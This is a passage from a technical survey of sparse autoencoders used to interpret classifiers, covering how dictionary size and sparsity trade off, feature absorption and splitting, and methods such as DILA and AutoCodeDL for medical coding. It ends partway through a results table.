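An intermediate method, which Gao and colleagues attribute to Braun and colleagues, leaves the network frozen and replaces the original embedding with its reconstruction. The autoencoder then learns to preserve the network's output rather than copy the embedding. Shu and colleagues list this method as the end-to-end SAE. In a classifier, an error that affects no class score would not increase this loss, so the autoencoder could use its limited number of active features for the parts of the embedding that the decision depends on.

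## How sparse should the code be, and how large the dictionary?

Anyone who trains a dictionary has to decide how many features can be active at once and how many to learn in total. L0, the average number of active features per input, determines how much a person has to read to understand one embedding. In a TopK autoencoder, L0 is $k$. The expansion factor is the number of features divided by the number of embedding dimensions. It was 3.3 for SPINE's word vectors (1,000 features for 300 dimensions) and about 28 for the dictionaries that Jin and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B.

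Raising either number usually improves the reconstruction. The features themselves may get better or worse.

### Reading the reconstruction curve

Researchers often report reconstruction as explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\sum_i \|x_i - \hat{x}_i\|_2^2}{\sum_i \|x_i - \bar{x}\|_2^2}$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average embedding. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and a dictionary that returns $\bar{x}$ for every input scores 0.

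O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders on embeddings of scientific abstracts. An OpenAI model had turned each abstract into a single vector of 1,536 dimensions. For 153,000 computer science abstracts, their reconstruction errors correspond to these explained variances:

| L0 | 3,072 features (expansion 2) | 6,144 features (expansion 4) | 12,288 features (expansion 8) |
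|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 77% | 79% | 81% |
| 32 | 82% | 84% | 85% |
| 64 | 85% | 87% | 88% |
| 128 | 88% | 89% | 91% |

In each column, reconstruction rises with L0 and gradually flattens. Quadrupling the dictionary helps about as much as doubling L0. Starting from 3,072 features and an L0 of 32, either change raises reconstruction from 82% to 85%. The larger dictionary of 12,288 features leaves half as many active features to read for each abstract as doubling L0 to 64 does, but there are four times as many features to interpret in total.

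In 2024, Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4 and fitted a formula to the error. According to the formula, a dictionary of 131,072 features explains about 58% of the variance at L0 32 and 66% at L0 128. With 16 million features, it explains about 70% and 77%. About 20% of the variance at L0 32 and 18% at L0 128 would remain unexplained however large the dictionary was. They suggest that some of this may be unstructured noise. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error at a given L0, so no single expansion factor suits every network.

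Newer benchmarks also measure how the network's output changes when the reconstruction replaces the embedding. Jin and colleagues used code from one of these, SAEBench, to test their BatchTopK autoencoders, which scored 0.962 out of 1 at L0 100. A score of 0 on this scale corresponds to replacing the embedding with zeros, which does so much damage that even poor reconstructions score well, as Gao and colleagues had already warned. Their 16-million-feature dictionary scored 98.2% on a similar measure, but GPT-4 using its reconstructions predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

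A better curve also doesn't guarantee a better dictionary. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every possible embedding with one active feature, by having a separate direction for each. Its features would not show what different inputs have in common.

### Too few active features

Suppose that "yellow" and "striped" have perpendicular directions in an embedding, and that each has strength 1 when present. Half the birds in a set of photographs are both yellow and striped, a quarter are only yellow, and a quarter only striped. If only one feature may be active per photograph, a dictionary with separate features for the two concepts can represent only one of them for each bird that has both. The squared error is 1 for those birds and 0 for the others, so the average is 0.5.

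Replacing the "striped" feature with one for "yellow and striped", whose direction lies halfway between the yellow and striped directions, leaves an error only on birds that are just striped. The squared error on those birds is 0.5, so the average falls to 0.125 and training favours the merged feature.

Adding a third feature removes the remaining error, because the dictionary can then have one feature for birds that are only yellow, one for birds that are only striped, and one for birds that are both. But no single feature is active for every yellow bird. If two features can be active at once, separate features for "yellow" and "striped" also give zero error, and merging them no longer reduces it.

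Real dictionaries also mix up concepts that occur together. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) looked for the feature that best matched the label "sports ball" in a dictionary of 2,048 features with an L0 of 32. The four images that activated it most were all tennis scenes, and one had no visible ball. It isn't clear that a higher L0 would have separated sports balls from tennis scenes.

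A dictionary can also fail to learn a concept because another is slightly stronger. Makelov, Lange and Nanda studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" (*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, 2024). Autoencoders trained on these sentences tended to learn only the stronger of two concepts the task depends on, even when the difference in strength was small. Makelov and colleagues called this feature occlusion and reproduced it in simple artificial models.

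### Too many active features

A high L0 allows the wrong directions to reconstruct the embedding as well as the right ones. Take the earlier example with three concepts whose directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ are 120 degrees apart in two dimensions, and suppose each input contains only one concept. With one active feature, a dictionary of three features can reach zero error only by learning the true directions. With two, it can also use

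$$e_1 = (0.5,\ 0.866), \qquad e_2 = (-1,\ 0), \qquad e_3 = (0.5,\ -0.866),$$

which are the true directions turned by 60 degrees. These also give zero error, because

$$d_1 = e_1 + e_3, \qquad d_2 = e_1 + e_2, \qquad d_3 = e_2 + e_3.$$

Each feature now responds to two of the three concepts. The dictionary is polysemantic, like the neurons it was meant to replace, and this does not show up in the reconstruction error. TopK has no additional loss that would favour the true directions. An L1 penalty would favour them, because the turned directions need feature values that sum to 2, while the true directions need a sum of only 1.

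Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment by Chen and colleagues that used data generated from 128 artificial features, so the true features were known. TopK autoencoders recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active features but only 23.4% with 50.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Gao and colleagues used the labels from 61 classification tasks, including sentiment and language identification, as a substitute for them. For each task, they looked for the single feature in a GPT-2 dictionary that best predicted the label. As L0 rose, these features predicted the labels better at first and then worse. At L0 512, not far below the embedding's 768 dimensions, many features were active so often that the code was hardly sparse. Larger dictionaries generally did better on this test.

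### Feature splitting and feature families

O'Neill and colleagues compared three dictionaries trained on astronomy abstracts, with 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 features and L0 values of 16, 32 and 64 respectively. All three had a general feature for periodic signals. The larger ones added narrower features with related directions, which is called feature splitting. Only the largest had a feature for quasi-periodic oscillations in blazars, which are galaxies with a jet pointing towards Earth. Since L0 rose together with dictionary size, the comparison can't separate their effects.

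Not every group of neighbouring features comes from splitting. The feature for luminous blue variables, a type of star, appeared in all three dictionaries. In the largest, it was the closest match for two new features, one for Lyman break galaxies and one for Lemaître–Tolman–Bondi models of the universe. The three topics have little in common except their similar abbreviations (LBV, LBG and LTB), which O'Neill and colleagues suggest may explain the match.

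Narrow features can be useful, since "oscillations in blazars" describes a paper better than "periodicity" does. But they can make a classifier harder to explain, because the influence of periodicity may be spread over several features, none of which looks important alone. Splitting a concept can also produce features that are hard to interpret. Makelov and colleagues found that autoencoders tended to use far more than two features for a concept with only two values, such as which of two names comes first, and that these features had no clear interpretation.

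The choice of settings affects which concepts a reader will see. At an L0 of 16, more than 1,100 of the 3,072 features in O'Neill and colleagues' smallest dictionary had almost identical directions in both larger dictionaries. The number of such matches dropped sharply at higher L0.

O'Neill and colleagues also found groups of related features, which they call feature families, inside a single dictionary. A family has a general parent feature and several rarer children. In one astronomy dictionary, for example, a family about machine learning included features for neural networks, Gaussian processes and regression. To find the families, they counted how often each pair of features was active for the same abstract, linked the pairs that were active together most often, and pointed each link from the more common feature to the rarer one. A typical family had five to seven features.

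In the two smaller astronomy dictionaries, parent features were active with their children about 11 times as often as the children were active with each other. A reader of such a code sees both the general concept and the specific one, and could add up a family's contributions to a class score. But only 24% to 36% of the features in the astronomy dictionaries belonged to a family that a language model could describe well, and the worst families seemed to have no shared meaning.

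### How common absorption is

SAEBench tests for feature absorption, as in the earlier example of a "starts with S" feature that misses "short". It uses all 26 letters, because anyone can check which letter a word starts with. The absorption rate measures how often a letter's general feature misses a word while a feature for that particular word is active. The benchmark measures splitting by the number of features needed to recognize a letter, so a value of 1 means no splitting.

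Jin and colleagues trained each type of autoencoder five times with an L0 of 100. The averages for Gemma 2 2B were:

| Autoencoder | Output score | Absorption rate | Features per letter | Automated interpretation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.9621 | 19.1% | 1.10 | 0.931 |
| Matryoshka | 0.9597 | 3.6% | 1.07 | 0.931 |
| OrtSAE | 0.9615 | 8.2% | 1.06 | 0.930 |
| C²R | 0.9628 | 6.6% | 1.04 | 0.931 |

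All three newer methods greatly reduce absorption. Matryoshka training reduces it most but lowers the output score by a quarter of a percentage point, while C²R removes about two thirds of it without lowering the score. The differences in splitting are too small to rank the methods, since the confidence intervals overlap.

The absorption rate depends on the language model. With BatchTopK, it was 14.7% on Llama 3 8B but only 0.7% on Qwen3 8B. C²R reduced these rates to 4.1% and 0.2%. A first-letter test is weak evidence of how often absorption affects the concepts that matter to, say, a toxicity classifier, where a general "insult" feature might fail to activate on one particular insult.

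### What happens to readability

Subramanian and colleagues tried several dictionary sizes for SPINE and chose 1,000 features. With 2,000 or more, the top words of each feature formed more coherent groups, but the codes did much worse as inputs for tasks such as text classification. The groups were less coherent with 500 features. In the extreme case, a dictionary with one feature for every word in the vocabulary would have perfectly readable features that carry no information about how words are related.

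O'Neill and colleagues found the opposite effect of size. One language model labelled each feature from the five abstracts that activated it most, and another used the label to predict which other abstracts would activate the feature. The median correlation between predicted and actual activation ranged from 0.65 to 0.71 for computer science and from 0.85 to 0.98 for astronomy. Correlations were higher for smaller dictionaries and lower L0, probably because broad features are easier to label.

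The two results may differ because the tests use different examples. SPINE's measure uses only a feature's top words, which are likely to be more alike when the feature is narrow. O'Neill and colleagues' test also includes abstracts that activate the feature weakly, and a narrow label makes these harder to tell from near misses.

Gao and colleagues found that short token patterns explained features best when the dictionary was large and L0 was low. A lower L0 therefore helped across the studies, but their results on dictionary size conflict. Gao and colleagues also warn that an overly broad explanation can score well. For example, a feature from an earlier study activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" got a high score, even though the feature stays inactive on many other phrases containing that word. Gao and colleagues expect this problem to grow as larger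 dictionaries produce more specific features.

Klotz and colleagues compared features directly with labels that people had given to images, without using written explanations. They trained dictionaries of 128 to 4,096 features on embeddings from two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, using bird photographs with 312 labelled attributes and everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. For each label, they looked for up to three features that together were active for the images with that label. Larger dictionaries produce more matches by chance, so the researchers subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder.

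For birds and CLIP, the features matched the labels best with a dictionary of 512 features for BatchTopK and 256 for Matryoshka training, and the match declined at larger sizes. It kept improving up to 2,048 features with TopK and 4,096 with JumpReLU, but a second test showed that some of this improvement was misleading. Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute of a bird, such as a plain breast to a spotted one, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off correctly. On this test, TopK did best with a small dictionary and got much worse as the size increased, even while its match with the labels improved. The features were probably responding to things that tend to occur with the attribute.

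Results were similar for the everyday scenes. As the dictionary grew, the match with the labels improved and then levelled off, but when Klotz and colleagues removed an object from the picture, the features of the largest dictionaries responded less reliably. They recommend dictionaries of moderate size.

This may not be a general rule. The decline was milder with DINOv2, and Matryoshka dictionaries for birds did best on the editing test at the largest sizes. With BatchTopK and Matryoshka training, the bird dictionaries also reconstructed new images less well as they grew, which suggests there were too few photographs to train them. A shortage of photographs can't explain the results for everyday scenes, where reconstruction kept improving with size.

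Klotz and colleagues also varied L0 in TopK dictionaries of 1,024 features. Values of 16 and 32 gave the best balance between the two tests, and the match with the labels got much worse above 32. The bird photographs each have about 32 labelled attributes, so the best L0 may depend on how many concepts a typical input contains.

The training objective seems to matter less for readability than for reconstruction. Raters in both the JumpReLU and gated studies found the new features about as interpretable as the old ones. The automated scores in the table above are also nearly identical. Plain TopK scored lower in a single run by Jin and colleagues, at 0.876 against about 0.92 for the other types.

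A bad dictionary can still get a high readability score. When Jin and colleagues removed the part of C²R that restricts its penalty to features with similar directions, the automated interpretation score rose to 0.987, the highest in that comparison, while the output score fell from 0.963 to 0.844. Subramanian and colleagues had found the same conflict between coherent features and accurate reconstruction, so they set a maximum reconstruction error and chose the most coherent dictionary that stayed below it.

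## How are sparse features connected to a classifier's decision?

A dictionary can show which concepts an embedding contains, but not which of them affect a class's score. To connect concepts to scores, researchers study a classifier's embeddings without changing the classifier, build the dictionary into the classifier, or train a new classifier on the features alone. One team tried two of these approaches on the same task, assigning diagnosis codes to medical notes.

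### Label attention

Hospitals record diagnoses and procedures as codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). A classifier that assigns these codes must handle long notes and thousands of possible codes. *A Label Attention Model for ICD Coding from Clinical Text* (Vu, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2020) used 52,722 notes and 8,929 codes, 60% of which occurred fewer than ten times.

Only a few words in a note matter for any one code, and they can be far apart. For the code for a personal history of prostate cancer, the classifier may have to combine "past medical history" with "prostate cancer" from further down the note. Vu and colleagues therefore computed a separate summary of the note for each code, a method they called label attention. With one row per token in $X$, it works as follows:

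1. A network turns the tokens into dense embeddings, the rows of $X$.
2. A nonlinear layer transforms them into $Z = \tanh(XW_z)$.
3. A second matrix gives each token a weight for each code, $A = \text{softmax}(ZW_c)$. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes each code's weights add up to 1 over the tokens.
4. The product $A^\top X$ contains one pooled embedding per code, which is the average of the token embeddings under that code's weights.
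5. Each code has its own small classifier, which turns the pooled embedding into a probability.

Label attention gives a rough explanation for a code, because a user can highlight the tokens with the largest weights for that code. Some of the highlights are puzzling, though.

### Reading a finished classifier

*Beyond Label Attention* (Wu, Wu and Sun, 2024), by the same three researchers who built DILA, introduces AutoCodeDL, which explains an existing label attention model without changing it. The paper introduces the method with a note in which label attention highlighted the word "and" for code 998.59, postoperative wound infection. The word came from the phrase "and wound breakdown dehiscence", where dehiscence means that a closed wound has reopened.

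A language model's embedding of a word also contains information about the words around it. With an autoencoder of 6,144 features, Wu and colleagues found three features in the embedding of "and". One was for prepositions and conjunctions (number 4787), one for the removal of damaged tissue (2388) and one for the failure of wounds to heal (3728). The information about the wound helps explain why "and" was highlighted, even though a conjunction is no evidence of an infection.

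This still doesn't show that the wound feature affects the infection code. To find out what a feature does, Wu and colleagues subtract it from the embedding and run the rest of the classifier again:

$$\tilde{x} = x - f_i h_i, \qquad \delta_i = p(x) - p(\tilde{x})$$

Here $f_i$ is the feature's value, $h_i$ is its direction, and $p(x)$ lists the probability of every code. A large positive entry in $\delta_i$ means the corresponding code's probability depended on the feature.

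If the embedding went straight into a linear decision layer, removing feature $i$ would lower the score of class $c$ by exactly $f_i(w_c \cdot h_i)$, and this experiment would be unnecessary. In the earlier example with three directions, concept 2 had strength 2 and direction $(-0.5,\ 0.866)$, so removing it would lower the score of a class with weights $(-3, 0)$ by $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. In a label attention model, removing a feature also changes how much attention the token gets, so Wu and colleagues had to measure the effect.

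Wu and colleagues did this for every active feature in a sample of notes and compiled a table that lists, for each feature, the tokens with the highest values and the codes whose probability dropped most. The tokens for feature 3728 include "dehiscence", "wound" and "breakdown". To explain a new prediction, AutoCodeDL takes the tokens that label attention highlights, finds their active features and looks them up in the table. Building the table took a couple of hours, but decomposing a new note takes about 0.04 seconds.

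A table entry describes the feature's effect in the sampled notes, which may differ from its effect for this particular "and". Still, the table pointed to the right code for 91% of the highlighted stop words (common words such as "and") that Wu and colleagues checked. Being sure about a single prediction would require ablating the feature in that note.

Subtracting the feature leaves the reconstruction error unchanged, so nothing else in the embedding changes. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, used a different procedure on a classifier for 70 families of aircraft. The classifier's last embeddings before pooling form a 7 × 7 grid over the image. Sharma set a feature to zero at one position or at all 49, decoded the modified code and passed the result to the pooling and decision layers. This also replaces the original embedding with its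 reconstruction, so Sharma needed another run with no feature removed to separate the two effects.

It takes less work to look at which predictions a feature tends to occur with. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for this. It collects the texts in which a feature is active and ranks the features by how the classifier labelled those texts. With a news classifier, a user can ask which features occur most often in articles that the classifier labelled "Business" when the correct label was "Sci/Tech". This is a quick way to find patterns in the errors, but it only shows an association between features and predictions.

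The position of the autoencoder also matters. AutoCodeDL and SAEfarer decompose the embedding of each token, so a user can see which word activated a feature. In *From Black Box to Biomarker* (2025), the autoencoder comes just after the attention pooling in a frozen model that detects Parkinson's disease from speech. Features there are closer to the decision, and a small dictionary is enough, but a user can no longer tell from the code where in the speech a feature occurred.

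### Building the dictionary into the attention layer

AutoCodeDL can list the features of a highlighted token, but the layer that computes the highlights stays as opaque as before. In DILA, Wu and colleagues replaced that layer. For a note with $s$ tokens, embeddings of $d$ dimensions, $m$ features and $c$ codes, the steps are:

1. The language model turns the note into dense embeddings $X_{note}$, with $s$ rows and $d$ columns.
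2. The autoencoder's encoder turns each row into a sparse code. Together these make up $F_{note}$, with $s$ rows and $m$ columns.
3. A feature-by-code matrix $A_{ficd}$, with $m$ rows and $c$ columns, holds one weight for each pair of a feature and an ICD code. The product $F_{note}A_{ficd}$ gives each token a score for each ICD code.
4. A softmax turns these scores into attention weights, $A_{laat} = \text{softmax}(F_{note}A_{ficd})$.
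5. The weights pool the dense embeddings, $X_{att} = A_{laat}^\top X_{note}$, which gives one vector of $d$ dimensions per ICD code.
6. A decision layer turns these vectors into predictions.

Wu and colleagues initialized the feature-by-code matrix from the ICD codes' short descriptions rather than from random numbers. For each code, they encoded the tokens of its description, averaged the resulting features and used the average as the code's column. Even before the matrix is trained, a token therefore gets a high weight for an ICD code if it shares strong features with the code's description.

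A short description activates few features, so most entries should start at or near zero. The loss has no term that penalizes these entries, so the trained matrix is probably still sparse mainly because it started that way. The matrix is also easier to read than $W_c$ in ordinary label attention. The values in $Z$ can be positive or negative, so the same weight in $W_c$ can increase attention to one token and reduce it to another. Feature values are never negative, so a positive weight in DILA always increases attention to tokens with that feature. For diabetes codes, the features with the largest weights include hypoglycemia, obesity and pancreatic abnormalities.

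However, steps 5 and 6 still use the dense embeddings. If the decision layer is linear for each code, as in Vu and colleagues' model, the score before it becomes a probability is

$$s_c = \sum_t a_{t,c}\,(w_c \cdot x_t) + b_c$$

The sparse matrix determines $a_{t,c}$, the attention that token $t$ gets for code $c$. The token's contribution, $w_c \cdot x_t$, depends on its dense embedding and the dense weights of the decision layer.

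Suppose a note has three tokens, "and", "wound" and "aspirin", and a wound feature has the values 1, 2 and 0 on them. If the feature's weight for the infection code is 1 and no other feature matters, the attention weights are 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. If the contributions $w_c \cdot x_t$ are 1, 3 and −2, the score is about 2.1, leaving out the constant. If we set the feature's weight to 0, all three tokens get equal attention and the score falls to 0.7.

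If the contribution of "wound" changes from 3 to −3 and the sparse matrix stays the same, the score is −1.9 with the feature's weight at 1 and −1.3 with it at 0, so the same positive weight now lowers the code's score. In general, drawing attention to a token raises the score only if the token contributes more than the current weighted average. Training should make it rare for a feature to lower the score this way, at least for common codes, but the architecture doesn't prevent it.

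The matrix is more accurately described as an explanation of where the classifier attends for each code, although Wu and colleagues present it as a global explanation of the predictions. Information that the dictionary misses can't affect the attention weights, but it can still affect the score through the dense embeddings. This may help explain why DILA was about as accurate as the dense model it was based on.

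### Classifying from the features alone

For the features to account for the whole score, the decision layer has to use the sparse code itself:

$$s_c = \sum_i w_{c,i} f_i + b_c$$

A classifier of this type is a concept bottleneck model, because all the information it uses passes through a set of concepts that people can name. In many earlier versions, people or a language model chose the concepts for each task in advance, with no guarantee that the network could detect them. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) instead trained an autoencoder on CLIP image embeddings, named its features, and only then trained a linear classifier on the features for each of four datasets. An L1 penalty on the classifier's weights keeps the number of features per class low.

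One explains a prediction by listing the largest terms in the sum. For two photographs of junkyards, the largest term was "corrosion", followed by "car" in one and "tractor" in the other. Some terms are less obvious, such as "toaster" for a junkyard with a corroded surface.

The terms in this sum add up to the score exactly. In a frozen classifier, the reconstruction error is part of the embedding and can change the score without appearing in any feature. Here the decision layer never receives that error, so whatever the dictionary misses can lower the accuracy but can't have a hidden effect on a prediction. However, the sum describes a new classifier and doesn't explain how CLIP detected corrosion.

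Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the idea to AI-text detectors, which can affect students and job applicants. In one version, they trained Gemma 2 2B as a detector and then fitted autoencoders to four of its layers. Each token has its own code, so they kept each feature's highest value in the document. They discarded the features that lacked an accurate description and used the rest to train a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs a probability) with an L1 penalty on its weights. Taking the highest value gives one short list of features per document, but a phrase that occurs once can count as much as one that occurs 20 times.

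The detector for AI-written reviews of scientific papers relied on very specific cues. One feature responds to double colons after bold section headings, and was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. Starting a sentence with "I" counted towards a human author, as did using "seem" to give an opinion.

Both of these methods learn the dictionary first and the class weights afterwards. *ClasSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the dictionary together with a matrix that assigns features to classes. A feature can belong to one class or several, but the total number of assignments is fixed. The score of a class is roughly the share of an image's active features that belong to it. If eight features are active and six belong to "Siamese cat", that class scores 0.75. Training raises the score of the correct class by changing both the assignments and which features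 the encoder activates.

Like DILA, ClasSAE has a matrix of features and classes, but ClasSAE computes the class score entirely from this matrix and the list of active features. Stępień and colleagues left the strength of each feature out of the score so that one very large value could not outweigh dozens of others.

A learned dictionary may also lack a concept that the user cares about. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a hybrid in which developers remove some of the learned features and add new ones for any concepts on the user's list that the remaining dictionary lacks. CLIP estimates which of these concepts each training image contains, so nobody has to label the images.

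### Sparse weights on dense dimensions

It is possible to shorten the sum without any dictionary. Wong and colleagues kept the dense embeddings of existing classifiers and replaced only the decision layer, with a penalty on its weights. For a class with weights $\beta$, the penalty is

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\beta\|_1\right)$$

This penalty is an elastic net, like the one in DILA's autoencoder, but it applies to the weights instead of the features. Wong and colleagues fitted a series of decision layers, from one whose weights were all zero to a fully dense one, and chose the sparsest whose accuracy was within 5% of the best. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, 20 to 30 of the 2,048 dimensions were enough for each class.

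Sparse weights limit how many coordinates a class can ever use. If a class has 20 weighted dense dimensions, its score has about 20 terms for every input. Sparse features limit how many coordinates are active for one input. If a class has a weight for every feature in a large dictionary and 32 features are active at a time, its score has 32 terms, which can differ between inputs and may come from thousands of features overall. Rao and colleagues and Dugan and colleagues use both kinds of sparsity, so a term appears only when a feature is active and has a weight.

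Sparse weights don't change what a dimension responds to, so a polysemantic dimension stays polysemantic, and someone still has to work out what each remaining dimension means. For text, Wong and colleagues made word clouds from the words that mattered most in the examples that activated each dimension most strongly. For images, they highlighted the important regions and also generated pictures that activate the dimension strongly. With standard image classifiers, the generated pictures were often hard to interpret, so the main examples come from classifiers trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the image.

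Even so, the shorter list helped to reveal faults. One BERT model was already known to treat mentions of identity groups as a sign of toxicity. With a sparse decision layer, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the word clouds for its toxic dimensions. The bias was less apparent in the dimensions that the dense layer weighted most. In a second model, which its developers had trained to avoid the bias, identity words made up 43% of the word clouds for the *non-toxic* dimensions. Adding "christianity" to one toxic comment lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.49, which changed the prediction.

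### How features get their names

Researchers usually name a feature by looking at its strongest examples. Sharma looked through the 50 image patches with the highest values for each feature and described what they had in common. One feature responded to the struts between the wings of biplanes. Another responded mainly to rear landing gear and sometimes to the area around the engine, but only on the Boeing 737. A short label such as "landing gear" would leave out most of these details.

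Naming thousands of features by hand takes too long, especially if the annotators have to be doctors, so for DILA, Wu and colleagues used a language model with medical training. At first they asked it whether a feature's examples had a medical theme, and it always said yes. They then gave it an intrusion test with four examples that activate the feature and one that doesn't. The test showed only the activating tokens, because nearby words often refer to other medical conditions. If the language model found the odd one out, they asked it to summarize the feature in at most eight words.

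Two medical experts checked a sample of the summaries and accepted most of them. Many of those they rejected were nearly right, such as "knee amputation" for a feature about amputations above the knee. In one case, the language model interpreted an abbreviation as a type of insulin without support from the examples. For dense dimensions, the rejected summaries were often too general to be useful, such as "related to medication".

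The strongest examples can also be misleading about how a feature behaves at lower values. Dugan and colleagues therefore gave the language model examples from the whole range of values, including documents where the feature was inactive. They checked the description by having the model use it to predict how strongly the feature would respond to 50 documents. Many descriptions are still too broad, like "stop" in Gao and colleagues' example. In an informal check with search patterns based on the descriptions, about half were almost exactly right, and the others tended to match text that did not activate the feature.

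Rao and colleagues named the features without using examples. CLIP gives similar embeddings to an image and to a text that describes it, so they compared each feature's direction with the embeddings of 20,000 common English words and used the closest word as its name. The names depend heavily on the vocabulary. Two features for different types of bridge both got the name "bridges". When Rao and colleagues added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the vocabulary, each feature got the right name. When they removed "bridges" instead, the names became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with well-known bridges of these types. A user who saw "lisbon" in an explanation might well conclude that the classifier had recognized the city.

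### What a user can inspect and edit

| Design | What a user can inspect | What an edit changes | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen classifier (AutoCodeDL) | The features of each token and the classes they tend to affect | An embedding, and through it any class | The reconstruction error and the later layers |
| Dictionary in the attention layer (DILA) | The weights that direct attention for each class | The attention for one class | What the dense embeddings contribute to the score |
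| Classifier on features alone | Every term in the score | A feature or a weight, with an exact effect on the score | How the network computes the features |
| Sparse weights on dense dimensions | The few dimensions that each class uses | A weight, with an exact effect on the score | What a polysemantic dimension stands for in a given input |

A user can easily look for mistakes in DILA by reading a code's column, without running the classifier. Wu and colleagues found that the code for athlete's foot had a link to ovarian cancer. They also examined a code for injections of platelet inhibitors, which the classifier often assigned wrongly. One of its largest weights was on a feature for trisomy disorders, a group of genetic conditions. Each code has its own column, so setting the unsuitable weights to zero can't affect any other code, but it corrected only a few of the errors.

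The effect of an edit is easier to predict in a bottleneck classifier, because removing a term changes the score by that term's value. Rao and colleagues tried this on a classifier whose training photographs always showed land birds on land and water birds on water. When they kept only the features with bird-related names, the classifier became better at recognizing birds in unusual surroundings. This kind of edit relies on the names, so a feature called "lisbon" could easily be kept or removed by mistake.

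Single features are often not enough to understand an existing classifier. Kerrigan and colleagues gave SAEfarer to five doctoral students who work on interpretability. The tool shows one feature at a time, but most of the students wanted to see all the features active in a given text. They also asked for whole articles, because they couldn't tell from a short excerpt whether the classifier had made a mistake or the article had the wrong label. When a user copies an excerpt into the tool's test box, the feature may activate differently because the surrounding text is missing.

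Inspecting a feature doesn't settle whether a classifier should use it. The double colons in AI-written reviews may be an accident of how one model formats its answers, and some researchers recommend removing all formatting features from detectors of AI-written text. Dugan and colleagues argue that a quirk could be legitimate evidence if AI-written text shows it consistently across contexts, and that the detector's provider should decide case by case.

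## Does a classifier lose accuracy when it uses sparse features?

An autoencoder computes the sparse code from the embedding alone, so the code can't contain information that the embedding lacks. It usually contains somewhat less, because the dictionary doesn't reconstruct the embedding perfectly. An ideal classifier with unlimited training data would therefore never do better with sparse features than with the dense embedding.

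In practice, classifiers sometimes gain accuracy from sparse features. Many of the classifiers compared below are linear, but the encoder that produces the sparse features is not, so it can expose patterns that a linear classifier would miss in the dense embedding. Sparse features might also help when labelled examples are scarce, since the concept to be predicted may already have its own feature. The result of a comparison therefore depends heavily on how good the competing dense classifier is.

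### Averaged word vectors

The early results favoured sparse codes. Faruqui and colleagues tested four sets of word vectors on six classification tasks, such as telling positive film reviews from negative ones, and on one task that compares the vectors with people's ratings of word similarity. Across all the tasks, the sparse codes scored 4.2 points higher on average than the dense vectors they came from. The average gain was 1.4 points for word2vec and 6.7 for a set of 48-dimensional multilingual vectors.

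Sparsity alone didn't produce these gains. When Faruqui and colleagues kept the vectors at their original length and set positive values to 1 and all others to 0, the average score fell from 71.0 to 69.0. The longer, learned codes reached 75.2. With GloVe, the gains grew as the code lengthened to 3,000 features, ten times the original 300 dimensions, and then began to shrink.

A likely reason is that averaging word vectors can cancel out opposite values. For five of the six classification tasks, Faruqui and colleagues averaged the vectors of the words in a text and trained a logistic regression on the average. If word vectors had a single dimension, on which "superb" was 1, "awful" −1 and "table" 0, a sentence with both "superb" and "awful" would average 0, as would one with only neutral words. A classifier meant to tell opinionated sentences from neutral ones could not separate the two.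 A non-negative code with one feature for each end of the dimension represents the three words as $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, 0)$. The first sentence then averages $(0.5, 0.5)$ and the second $(0, 0)$, so a linear classifier can easily separate them.

The encoder helps here because it acts on each word before averaging. A more powerful classifier applied to the dense average couldn't recover information lost in the averaging. A longer code also gives the classifier more weights to fit, in this case 3,000 instead of 300.

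Subramanian and colleagues had more mixed results with SPINE. Their codes built from GloVe improved accuracy on all six classification tasks, including a rise from 82.8% to 88.2% at sorting questions by type. With codes built from word2vec, accuracy rose on three tasks and fell on three. Some of these differences are tiny, such as a loss of about four of 717 test posts on the task of telling posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. Agreement with people's ratings of word similarity fell for both sets of vectors. That task involves no trained classifier, so the codes couldn't benefit from being easier to learn from.

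The same paper has some indirect evidence about averaging. Subramanian and colleagues also used Faruqui and colleagues' method to make 1,000-feature codes, which beat both sets of dense vectors on all five tasks that use averages. The sixth task is deciding how the words in a three-word noun phrase group together, and its classifier gets the three word vectors end to end instead of an average. There the codes scored about 3 and 6 points below the two sets of dense vectors. But Faruqui and colleagues had found gains on this task too, so the pattern is not consistent.

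Another explanation, from Subramanian and colleagues, is that sparse features capture the salient properties of words directly, which makes good weights easier to find. A feature for place names, for example, would help a classifier identify phrases. Both explanations suggest that the advantage should shrink when a stronger network produces the dense vectors and a better classifier uses them.

### DILA and its dense counterpart

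DILA, the classifier that assigns diagnosis and procedure codes to medical notes, allows a closer comparison because Wu and colleagues retrained its dense counterpart with the same settings. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines precision (the share of assigned codes that are correct) and recall (the share of correct codes that the classifier assigns). Micro F1 pools all decisions, so common codes dominate it. Macro F1 averages the F1 of each code, so a rare code counts as much as a common one. They also report AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

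| Measure | Dense model, retrained | DILA | Dense model, published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 | 54.6 | 54.9 | 59.6 |
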